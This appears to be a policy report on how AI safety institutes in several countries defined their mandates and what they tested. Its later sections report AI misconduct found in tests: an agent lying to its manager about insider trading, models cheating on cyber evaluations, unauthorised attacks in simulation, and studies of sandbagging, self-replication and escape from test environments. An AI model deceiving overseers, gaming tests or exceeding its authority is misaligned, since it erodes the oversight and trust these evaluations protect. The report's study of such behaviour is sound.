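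The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced the institute on 1 November, while Harris was in London. The institute would support the department's tasks under the order, develop standards for testing AI and identifying AI-made content, and give researchers places to test AI. Its remit covered "emerging AI risks" as well as "known impacts", much the same distinction Harris made that day. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists best practices for reducing algorithmic discrimination and support for privacy-preserving AI.

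The department also wanted the institute to lead the government's work on "evaluating the most advanced AI models", which went beyond the guidance that Biden had asked NIST to write. It may have been following the British example, since Sunak had announced a testing institute six days earlier and the Americans were about to agree a partnership with it.

### The American strategy of May 2024

The US institute published its strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as the Seoul summit began. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the vision rests on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute planned to advance the science, spread good practice, and support organisations working on AI safety. It aimed to address the lack of standard measurements for frontier AI and the poor state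 of testing methods.

*Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a summary by the American National Standards Institute, describes the US AI Safety Institute's work as covering "the spectrum of risks" to national security, public safety and individual rights. The strategy also mentions risks to human oversight, but it mainly groups risks by what AI might damage. A threat to public safety could come from a criminal, a disobedient AI agent or a badly designed product. Grouping risks this way avoids arguments about causes, but it gives testers less guidance than the British list of four areas.

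The three were listed together, but the institute may not have given them equal attention. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, told the think tank CSIS that the institute focused on advanced AI, especially frontier models, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. But older, simpler programs can also threaten individual rights, for example by unfairly rejecting loan applicants.

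### The memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) first gave the US institute its own testing task, with deadlines. Biden named "deliberate misuse and accidents" as sources of risk and made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing of models before and after release.

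The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to find out whether they could:

- help with cyberattacks
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the creation of other models with these abilities

The third item's wording covers both misuse and misalignment. It applies to an agent that attacks a hospital, whether a criminal ordered the attack or the agent did it without being told to.

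Biden left nuclear risks to the Department of Energy and the classified testing of models' hacking ability to the National Security Agency. Agencies had to share the results of their AI safety tests with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The institute had to report to the president at least once a year on the test results, whether the risks needed reducing and how good the testing methods were. If it or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would pass the findings and any recommendations to the developer, but the memorandum did not give it the power to block a release.

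The memorandum addressed societal harm in two places. The voluntary tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and the safety of individuals, "as appropriate". The institute also had to publish guidance for developers on societal risks, and the memorandum's example of these, people using models to harass or impersonate others, is a form of misuse. The memorandum listed no civil rights risks for the two-model test, which had a deadline, but the institute could add other risks it identified.

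Officials also justified the institute by its value to American industry. *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a White House fact sheet on the memorandum, argued that the country would benefit fully from AI only if Americans knew when to trust it. A government can make that case for testing without citing misuse or misalignment.

### The two mandates compared

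| Subject | Britain, founding paper | United States, order, strategy and memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of how much a model helps malicious people | In the order's model definition; the institute leads unclassified tests |
| Nuclear weapons | Not named separately from other weapons | In the model definition; the Department of Energy leads tests |
| Cyberattacks | Tests of help with cybercrime | In the model definition; the institute runs unclassified tests, the National Security Agency classified ones |
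| Disinformation and manipulation | Under both misuse and societal impacts | Standards for authenticating AI content; no disinformation test named in the memorandum |
| Bias, privacy and rights | Part of one of the four test areas | Part of the strategy; tests "as appropriate" |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception, replication and adaptation | Evasion of oversight in the model definition; tests of "system autonomy" |
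| Safeguards | One of the four test areas | Guidance for developers on testing them |
| Jobs | A warning in the foreword, no tests | A principle in the order, no task for the institute in the memorandum |
| Power over companies | None; access is voluntary | Testing is voluntary; companies must report to the Department of Commerce |

By late 2024 the two institutes had similar mandates on misuse and loss of control. The biggest difference was that Britain made societal harm a separate test area. Britain began by creating a testing body and expected its work to inform later rules, while Biden first asked a standards agency to write guidance and added a firm testing assignment a year later.

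The US institute's starting point fits an explanation based on NIST's existing expertise better than one based on speeches. NIST already wrote standards, so Biden asked it for more of them. NIST also kept other AI work outside the institute, so the institute's narrow task did not mean that the agency had abandoned the wider subject. *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), a presentation by the agency's director, lists the institute as one of three parts of NIST's AI programme, alongside an innovation lab that works on making AI more functional and trustworthy.

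### Did the speeches come first?

In Britain, Sunak's speech came only a week before the mandate. Officials are unlikely to have designed an institute in that time, so he was probably announcing a plan that was already in draft. Much of the design already existed, since officials had put model evaluation on the summit's agenda in early September and the taskforce had spent four months building a team to do it.

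Harris's speech cannot have influenced the US order, because Biden signed it two days before she spoke. The strategy came later, in May 2024, and its "spectrum of risks" resembles her "full spectrum of AI risk", but the phrase was already in use. In the British launch announcement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed independent evaluations "across the spectrum of risks", which is closer to the strategy's wording than Harris's phrase is.

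The order also covers systems escaping human control, a danger that Biden and Harris left out of their speeches that week. One of its definitions includes evasion of oversight, and one of its rules requires companies to provide information about self-replication. The most likely source of this concern is the technical debate. In May, Shevlane and colleagues had listed dangerous skills that included breaking into computers, deceiving people and helping to design weapons, which correspond to the order's three examples. Companies are another possible source, since leading American developers had agreed to voluntary commitments on safety and security with the White House in July.

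The memorandum's timing is even weaker evidence that the speeches shaped the institute's mandate. Biden had called for the memorandum in his order a year earlier. According to FedScoop, the institute had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before it received the instruction to test two models. The instruction therefore confirmed work that the institute had arranged itself.

### The same officials on both sides

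The matching sentences in Britain almost certainly mean that the speech, the founding paper and Donelan's letter share some text, but they don't show who wrote it first. A speechwriter may have borrowed from a draft of the founding paper, or officials may have copied the speech into the paper so that it agreed with the prime minister. Both explanations are plausible because the speech and the paper were only a week apart, and the same people may have worked on the two documents.

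The American evidence is more direct because it identifies the people involved. When the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* introduced Kelly as director, Biden's deputy chief of staff called her "a driving force" behind the executive order. She moved from the White House to run the institute that would carry out part of the order, so she knew the president's priorities firsthand.

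However, the department credited Kelly specifically with the order's domestic parts, including its work on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. The institute concentrated on frontier models, although her own interests would probably have led it towards societal harm. She said that its first priority was to carry out the tasks Biden had given NIST. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, came from NIST, where she had led work on its framework for managing AI risks. The tasks and the agency seem to have shaped the institute's work more than the director's background did.

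Shared authorship of the speeches and mandates weakens the case that the speeches shaped the institutes, but grouping the risks could still have mattered. Officials who thought of misuse and loss of control as two results of the same capabilities could write that idea into a prime minister's speech and an institute's mandate in the same week. In that case, the leaders' role was to approve the idea and commit to it publicly. After Sunak had promised that the institute would examine bias, leaving bias out of the mandate published a week later would have been awkward.

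## Mandates in the European Union, Asia and Canada

The European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and in May 2024 their leaders backed the Seoul statement on cooperation in AI safety science. The mandates of their five institutes name different risks, and only one of the five bodies can investigate a company. The mandates therefore have less in common than one would expect if the shared texts had shaped them.

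| Body and start | Misuse | Loss of control | Societal harm | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, February 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, in the 2025 Code of Practice | Yes, in the Code | Partly under manipulation; bias and privacy only as further risks to consider | Evaluates models and investigates breaches of the AI Act |
| Japan, February 2024 | Disinformation and attacks on AI systems | Not named | Fairness and privacy, in its definition of safety | None |
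| Singapore, May 2024 | Not named | Not named | Not named | None |
| South Korea, November 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons | Models that get around human oversight | Not among its priority examples | None of its own; the science minister enforces the AI law |
| Canada, November 2024 | Disinformation, cyberattacks, election interference, fraud | Systems that "hinder human oversight" | Not named separately | None |

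### The Bletchley wording in EU law

The European Commission created its AI Office before the EU had finished the law that the office would enforce. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the office responsible for developing ways to evaluate the capabilities of general-purpose models, watching for "unforeseen risks" and investigating possible breaches of the coming AI Act. The Commission mentioned harm to public interests and fundamental rights, but not misuse or loss of control. It also asked the office to speed up the use of trustworthy AI and support European competitiveness. Britain had excluded such work from its institute.

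In the European Union, the AI Act itself paired misuse with control. Legislators reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. They wrote in Recital 110 that "international approaches" had identified a need to watch for "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That 14-word phrase appears verbatim in the Bletchley Declaration.

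The rest of the sentence follows the G7 code for developers almost item by item, from weapons and hacking to bias and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". At Bletchley, governments had put bias and the dangers of frontier models in separate paragraphs. EU legislators borrowed from both texts but listed bias alongside those dangers.

A recital explains a law but imposes no duties. The duties depend on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Legislators therefore defined these risks by a common cause, the models' capabilities. The definition fits a biased hiring program much less well than a model that can design a pathogen, because simple software can be just as biased. The Act covers hiring programs separately, under its rules for high-risk systems.

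The matching wording does not establish that the Bletchley Declaration led to the duties. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators may have wanted rules for the most capable models anyway and cited the declaration in support.

### From a recital to four named risks

The Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models before release, including by attacking them to find flaws, according to *Recital 114*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act left the details to a code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code after taking comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties.

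Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security. They named four risks that a company must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
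- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, runs tests and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the process before it puts the model on the market, and must report to the AI Office on what it did.

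Samwald and colleagues distinguished misalignment from loss of control more carefully than any summit text had. They listed misalignment as a propensity of the model and a possible source of risk, alongside discriminatory bias and a tendency to resist changes to its goals, and they listed loss of control as one of the outcomes. They also adapted the testing to both misuse and misalignment. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must reduce the chance that the model deceives them by hiding what it can do.

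The code requires less of companies on societal harms. Legislators had listed bias and privacy in the recital beside weapons and self-replication, but bias and privacy are not among the code's four risks. Samwald and colleagues list discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power only as examples for companies to consider when looking for further systemic risks. A company may consider bias and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, but it cannot skip the assessment of weapons or loss of control on the same grounds.

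This is the most concrete effect of the Bletchley grouping outside Britain and the United States. The drafters state that they chose the four risks "taking into account international approaches", citing the recital. But they also knew the subject first-hand. Bengio had advised the British taskforce, and Marietje Schaake, another chair, had led the Bletchley session on AI in society. The vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the British department's only frontier AI researcher, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2023 paper on model evaluation. These people would probably have put weapons and loss of control near the top of the list even without a declaration to cite.

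Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Those that sign can use the code to show compliance, while those that refuse must show it another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Enforcement was due to begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Only the Commission enforces these rules, and companies that break them can face fines, according to an encyclopedia entry, *European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

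Listing a risk therefore has different consequences in the EU and in Britain. If the British institute lists loss of control, its own staff study it, and companies may decline to help. Companies under the EU's code have to test for loss of control themselves because the code lists it, and the AI Office can check the results. The code's wording has to be precise, because lawyers will argue over it. The British institute can take up a neglected risk whenever its staff notice one, whereas a company under the code has little reason to spend money on a risk it need not assess.

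### Existing agencies in Japan and Singapore

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an AI safety institute in December 2023. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* quotes him as saying that "international awareness of AI safety has been growing" and that Japan needed a body to research evaluation methods and create standards. He was responding to other governments' actions, much as Yoon did in Seoul five months later.

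Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced the country's institute on 14 February 2024. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) doesn't mention any risks, but lists three provisional tasks: studying criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety, studying evaluation methods, and working with the British and American institutes.

Later documents are more specific, but they don't pair misuse with loss of control. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), a set of slides, lists the institute's scope as social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data. The institute can adjust this scope "while considering global trends". The slides also say the institute "is not an R&D organization". Its planned work included advice on disinformation, bias and the security of AI systems.

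The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) defined AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security, transparency and lower "societal risks", which include "physical, psychological and economic risks". Britain had used the same three adjectives in its scope paper for Bletchley. Japanese officials may have borrowed them, but they are common words. In the report, security means protecting AI systems from outside attack, whereas misuse usually means attacking others with AI. The report noted that the United States had widened its scope to national security, but did not adopt that scope.

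The institute's host agency and Japan's existing guidance explain this mandate rather well. The institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also sets digital skill standards for businesses. Ten ministries and five public bodies founded it, so they probably found a broad, neutral scope easier to agree on. In January 2024, before the institute existed, officials began comparing Japan's AI guidelines for business with the American framework for managing AI risks. The institute then based its guide to safety evaluation on the Japanese guidelines.

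Singapore's government designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, as the country's safety institute in May 2024, in the same week as the Seoul summit. Josephine Teo, the information minister, had launched the centre in June 2022, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). That was almost six months before the release of ChatGPT. The centre describes its purpose as helping industry to digitalise and strengthening Singapore's position as a "trusted hub in the digital economy".

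On its *About Us* page, the Singapore AI Safety Institute says its purpose is to lead the country's AI testing and help fill gaps in global safety science. The statement mentions none of the three groups of risk. Teo had chaired the Bletchley session on loss of control, so the omission does not come from ignorance of the subject. A small state that wants to be useful to every partner may prefer to offer testing without taking a position on the dangers.

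### South Korea and Canada after the Seoul summit

South Korea's institute follows a summit text more closely than any other national institute outside Britain and the United States. On its *AI Safety Assessment* page, the Korea AI Safety Institute says it defines the risks needing national attention "based on global discussions". Its two examples are models that could help people develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. Those are the two severe risks in the Seoul ministerial statement, in the same order.

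President Yoon mentioned neither risk when he announced the institute at Seoul, so the institute took its priorities from the negotiated text rather than from his speech. However, South Korea co-hosted the summit, so its officials may have helped write the passage they later cited.

Others involved with the institute grouped the risks differently. *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, an Asia Business Daily article about the institute's first director, sorts them into loss of control, human misuse, and technical limitations such as bias. It puts AI weapons under loss of control, although using a weapon that obeys its owner is misuse.

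The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* also includes support for Korean AI companies. The institute opened in November 2024, a month before parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which gave it a legal basis, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute (2025) quote the start of the act's article on the institute, which refers to risks to people's lives, bodies and property. Like the American strategy, the article groups risks by what AI might damage. The act also contains safety duties for frontier AI, but the science minister is responsible for enforcing it, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

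Canada put misuse first. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) cites the possible misuse of AI in disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister who launched the institute, had chaired the misuse session at Bletchley, where, according to The Logic, he first showed interest in such a centre.

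The Canadian AI Safety Institute says it works on synthetic content, such as AI-made material used for impersonation and fraud, and on systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". That phrase resembles the Seoul wording and is vague enough to cover both a model that helps a terrorist and one that disobeys its operator.

The Canadian government promised funding for its testing institute seven months before the launch, but in November 2024 a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to test models before release. The government split the research between independent academics, whom a research charity would fund, and the National Research Council, which would work on government priorities such as cybersecurity. These partners may have influenced the eventual programme more than the dangers listed in a press release did.

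### How alike were the first three?

Araujo and colleagues looked for features shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the "first wave". They chose these three because all had emerged from the process around Bletchley and focused on safety evaluations. They excluded the EU's office because it is a regulator, and thought that France, with its emphasis on innovation, might be starting a second wave. They had too little information to classify Singapore or Canada.

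Araujo and colleagues found that the three institutes were technical government bodies with a specific safety mandate and no regulatory powers. All three did research, worked on standards and promoted cooperation. But the cases were chosen partly for their similarity, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of a common cause than it would otherwise be. Araujo and colleagues also used the Bletchley passage on misuse and control to explain what the institutes meant by safety. That explanation fits Britain's institute, but Japan's official definition four months later included neither misuse nor control. The institutes' research also differed. Japan planned to rely on other institutes' research, and only Britain had published significant evaluations by October 2024.

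Araujo and colleagues collected differing criticisms of the institute model. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that developers could game the tests, that the tests neglected bias, and that testing an AI model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. American interest groups complained that emphasizing safety would hold back innovation and help China. Others pointed out that only rich countries had institutes, or feared that voluntary cooperation with companies would make governments less willing to regulate. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish their priorities and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can see which risks they have postponed. Publishing them would also make it much easier to trace the influence of political language.

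### The network launched in San Francisco

The institutes formalised their cooperation on 20 and 21 November 2024. Ten members joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the Seoul statement that proposed the network but were not among the founders. Kenya, the only member that was not a rich country, took the remaining place instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

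In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) calls its members "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". The statement sets four priorities, which Tech Policy Press lists as research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Because these are activities rather than dangers, Japan could sign without adopting Britain's view of loss of control, and the EU without giving up its powers.

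Members divided their first joint work into three tracks: the risks of synthetic content, joint testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that they announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and presented the results of a first joint test. Japan and Singapore led the session on testing models in several languages.

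Synthetic content was an easy first research topic for the network. Faked videos worry governments that care about fraud, elections or children's safety, and governments can fund research on detecting them without believing that AI could escape human control. The topic covers both misuse and societal harm but has little to do with loss of control, so the network's first announced research funding did not follow the Bletchley Declaration's pairing of misuse with loss of control.

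### Declarations, domestic law and host agencies

The dates partly support the idea that summit texts influenced mandates. South Korea and Canada, which opened their institutes six months after the Seoul summit, both mentioned human oversight, while Japan, which founded its institute before the summit, did not. But Japan still left human oversight out of its definition of safety in February 2025, nine months after Seoul, so backing a summit text did not oblige a government to write its contents into a mandate.

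The summit declarations do little to explain the institutes' powers. None included a request for governments to give institutes authority over companies, and the EU's office has that authority because the EU was already writing a law. The mandates' economic aims also have domestic origins. Alongside safety, the mandates cover European competitiveness, Korean companies, Singapore's standing as a trusted hub and what the Canadian government called "Canada's AI advantage", and none of these aims follows from a fear of misuse or misalignment.

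China adopted the grouping without setting up an AI safety institute. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and by April 2024 a Chinese standards committee had told companies to pay attention to long-term risks including deception by AI, self-replication and biological weapons. According to Araujo and colleagues, the same guidance has detailed tests for ethnic discrimination and for content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, but no required measures for the long-term risks. By then China also had a network of safety organisations with weak links to the government.

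Five mandates are too few to measure how much the declarations mattered. South Korea differs from Japan in its timing, host agency, law and role at the summit, and any of these could explain the difference in wording. The five governments also did not decide independently, since the later ones could watch the earlier ones and the same experts advised several of them. Still, Japan and Singapore set up institutes to test AI without naming loss of control in their mandates, so governments did not need to group loss of control with misuse to want an institute.

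## What the institutes tested

The mandates named broad subjects, which testers had to turn into experiments. Britain's institute published its plan in February 2024, three months after its launch. Since then, it and its American counterpart have mostly published results on what models can do, especially to help hackers or people trying to make weapons.

### The British plan of February 2024

The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists four areas for testing new models: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. These are close to the four areas in the founding paper, but staff had changed two.

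The institutes narrowed their misuse testing to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence, which they thought could cause large-scale harm if left unchecked. The founding paper had also listed persuasion and large-scale disinformation under misuse.

The plan replaced "loss of control" with "autonomous systems" and attributed that category to the October discussion paper, whose heading had been "loss of control". The new name is more practical for testers, who can give an agent a computer and see what it manages to do but cannot stage a trial in which humanity loses control of AI. The plan's examples are systems that copy themselves online, persuade or deceive people, or create AI models more capable than themselves.

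All of these are abilities. Staff defined evaluations as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system", which did not obviously cover propensity evaluations, or tests of what a system tends to do. The plan's description of autonomous systems omits the founding paper's reference to "tendencies".

Under societal impacts, staff planned to study how talking to AI systems affects people and what tasks people use them for. Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, led this work. Hogarth (2024) listed the same four areas that week in *Third progress report* and said the institute had started testing models before their release.

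The institute said it set these priorities after consulting industry and academia. It chose risks that it considered "both significant and plausible" and that it could test with its own expertise or a partner's.

### What the institute showed at Bletchley

The plan also describes the demonstrations that the institute and its partners gave at the Bletchley summit. Staff stressed that these were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to present robust research.

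To assess misuse risk, the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and compared language models with experts on each. It concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. That conclusion rested on experts' judgement, because nobody had measured how novices did without a model. Other work found that models and web search often gave users much the same information. Models could also coach a user through a problem, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

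The institute's researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. This trend shows how quickly models improved at biology, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone could use the answers to make a weapon.

To test societal impacts, staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model for career advice. If a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, 93% of the model's answers suggested diplomacy and only 4% suggested work as a historian. For the same teenager with poorer parents, diplomacy fell to 13% and history rose to 74%. Staff chose career advice because it could plausibly affect what a real person earns.

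In one demonstration of an autonomous system, METR, the research group formerly called ARC Evals, told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. The institute presented this under loss of control because the agent planned the steps itself. But a person had ordered the theft, so it is equally a demonstration of misuse.

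Apollo Research instead tested what an agent would do without being told to. It put a model in charge of a fictional company's investments and told it that insider trading was illegal. Simulated colleagues warned the model that the company might go bankrupt, and one then passed on a tip about a coming merger. The agent bought the shares 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about the tip afterwards. This was close to a propensity evaluation, since nobody had told the agent to break the law or to lie. But the researchers had built a single high-pressure scenario, and the institute drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

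### Test results from 2024 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute left societal impacts out of its first published results, a May 2024 post titled *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The post covers five anonymous models that the public could already use. Staff gave the models 105 hacking puzzles, most of them written for high-school students, and more than 600 questions in chemistry and biology. They compared the models with human experts, who had web search and up to an hour for each question.

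Staff also gave the strongest models software tasks to complete as agents. They justified these tests by citing the risks of both misuse and "inadvertent misalignment", but measured only whether the agents could finish the work. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) described the testing as focused on how models could undermine national security. That description fits the hacking, chemistry and biology tests, but it leaves out misalignment, which was one of the two reasons for testing agents.

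Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before their release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. Neither includes a test of bias, privacy or unprompted deception.

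The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on different hacking exercises, and for each model they got opposite results when comparing it with the best earlier model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of the American tasks, against 35% for the best earlier model, but led by 36% to 29% on the British tasks for beginning cybersecurity professionals. o1 led by 45% to 35% on the American tasks and trailed by 36% to 46% on the British ones. Small differences may be due to chance, and o1 had trouble using software tools, but the rankings were inconsistent even though hacking exercises are among the easiest tests to score.

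In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests on more than 30 models. The best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of the beginner-level hacking tasks, while the best models two years later completed half. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

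The UK AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control, but most of the chapter's results are about capability. Staff described self-replication as models copying themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", and measured whether models could complete simplified versions of the necessary steps. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at keeping a copy running. The institute pointed out in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself.

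Staff looked for one unprompted behaviour, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests with an automated monitor and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could have missed sandbagging that didn't show up in a model's written reasoning.

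AI models got much better at hacking in 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July, four American and other closed models had completed it, the best in seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed it in one out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so real companies should be harder to attack.

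The same hacking tests also began to produce evidence about how models tend to behave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it published a test designed to measure unprompted behaviour. In the test's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models had.

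The table leaves out work on safeguards, which the institutes tested throughout.

| Published results | Misuse capability | Autonomous capability | Propensity | Societal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2024, five models | Science answers mostly near expert level; over half of high-school hacking puzzles solved by the best models | Two models finished 20–40% of software tasks under an hour, and none of the long ones | None | None |
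| NIST, November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology answers mostly well below expert level; hacking as above | 57% of the best human improvement when refining other AI models | None | None |
| NIST, December 2024, o1 | Biology similar to earlier models; hacking as above | 48% on the same measure | None | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025, over 30 models | First expert-level hacking tasks completed; biology answers well above expert level | Over 40% of hour-long software tasks; over 60% on self-replication tests | No spontaneous sandbagging found | Persuasion, emotional reliance, AI agents in finance |
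| NIST, July 2026, Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32 in the network attack, on average | None separately | None | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | None | None | More unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models | None |

### A count by risk group

The British institute's blog gives a broader sample than these large exercises. The count below includes each post from February 2024 to October 2026 that introduces a test of AI models, reports results from one, or describes a study of how people use or respond to AI. It excludes exercises covering several groups, general testing methods, defensive work, posts about the July 2026 accident, and research on safeguards and oversight. Each post counts once, under its main subject, judged by its title and summary.

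| Main subject | Posts | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse capability | 10 | Seven on hacking, two on biology or laboratory work, one on fraud |
| Autonomous capability | 3 | Self-replication, escape from a test environment, working out who is running the test |
| Propensity | 5 | Misaligned behaviour in general, what triggers it, sabotage of safety research, cheating, unauthorised attacks |
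| Societal effect | 7 | Persuasion, voters' use of chatbots, productivity, use of AI agents, attitudes to human-like AI, flattery, whether AI admits to being AI |

Capability evaluations make up 13 of the 25 posts. The classification of two other posts, one on flattery and one on whether a chatbot admits to being an AI, is debatable. The institute files them under "human influence", but they describe what models tend to do. Counting them as propensity posts would give seven posts on propensity and five on societal effect. The seven hacking posts are also relevant to loss of control.

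The first of the five posts on propensity appeared in November 2025, two years after Apollo Research's insider-trading demonstration. Nine of the ten posts on misuse capability date from 2026, when models were becoming much better at hacking.

None of the 25 titles or summaries mentions bias. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine it, and staff did so for the summit, but then turned to other effects on society. In the Trends Report, they said they concentrate on impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" and not on more diffuse economic or environmental effects. Political persuasion fits that description because larger models are more persuasive, but bias fits it less well because much weaker models were biased too.

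### National security first in the United States

The American institute had narrowed its focus by June 2024. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in slides published with Tabassi (2024) in *AI Innovation Lab* that it would test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". A few weeks earlier, the institute's strategy had also covered public safety and individual rights.

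In May 2024 NIST launched ARIA, a separate programme for testing AI in its social setting, which it described as a way to measure risks and impacts in real use. The institute's results include no societal tests partly because NIST divided the risks between ARIA and the institute.

In July 2024 NIST released draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Its three examples of risk closely follow those in Biden's executive order, except that the third is narrower. The order's version, deceptive evasion of human oversight, could include loss of control, where a model acts against its developer. In NIST's summary of the guidance, the example is a model that helps "bad actors" to act "in a deceptive and obfuscated manner", which covers only misuse.

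The change was reasonable in a document about misuse, and guidance on misalignment could have followed. But NIST then published a second draft of the misuse guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a further document, about measuring uplift. Uplift is how much a model's help improves what people can do, and it matters mainly for misuse. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI.

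In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The founding members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, including the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories, and from the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests and assess national security risks together.

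The taskforce's founding members included no civil rights or employment agency. NIST said the work would help prevent adversaries from "misusing American innovation", and did not mention models that might act against their operators. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

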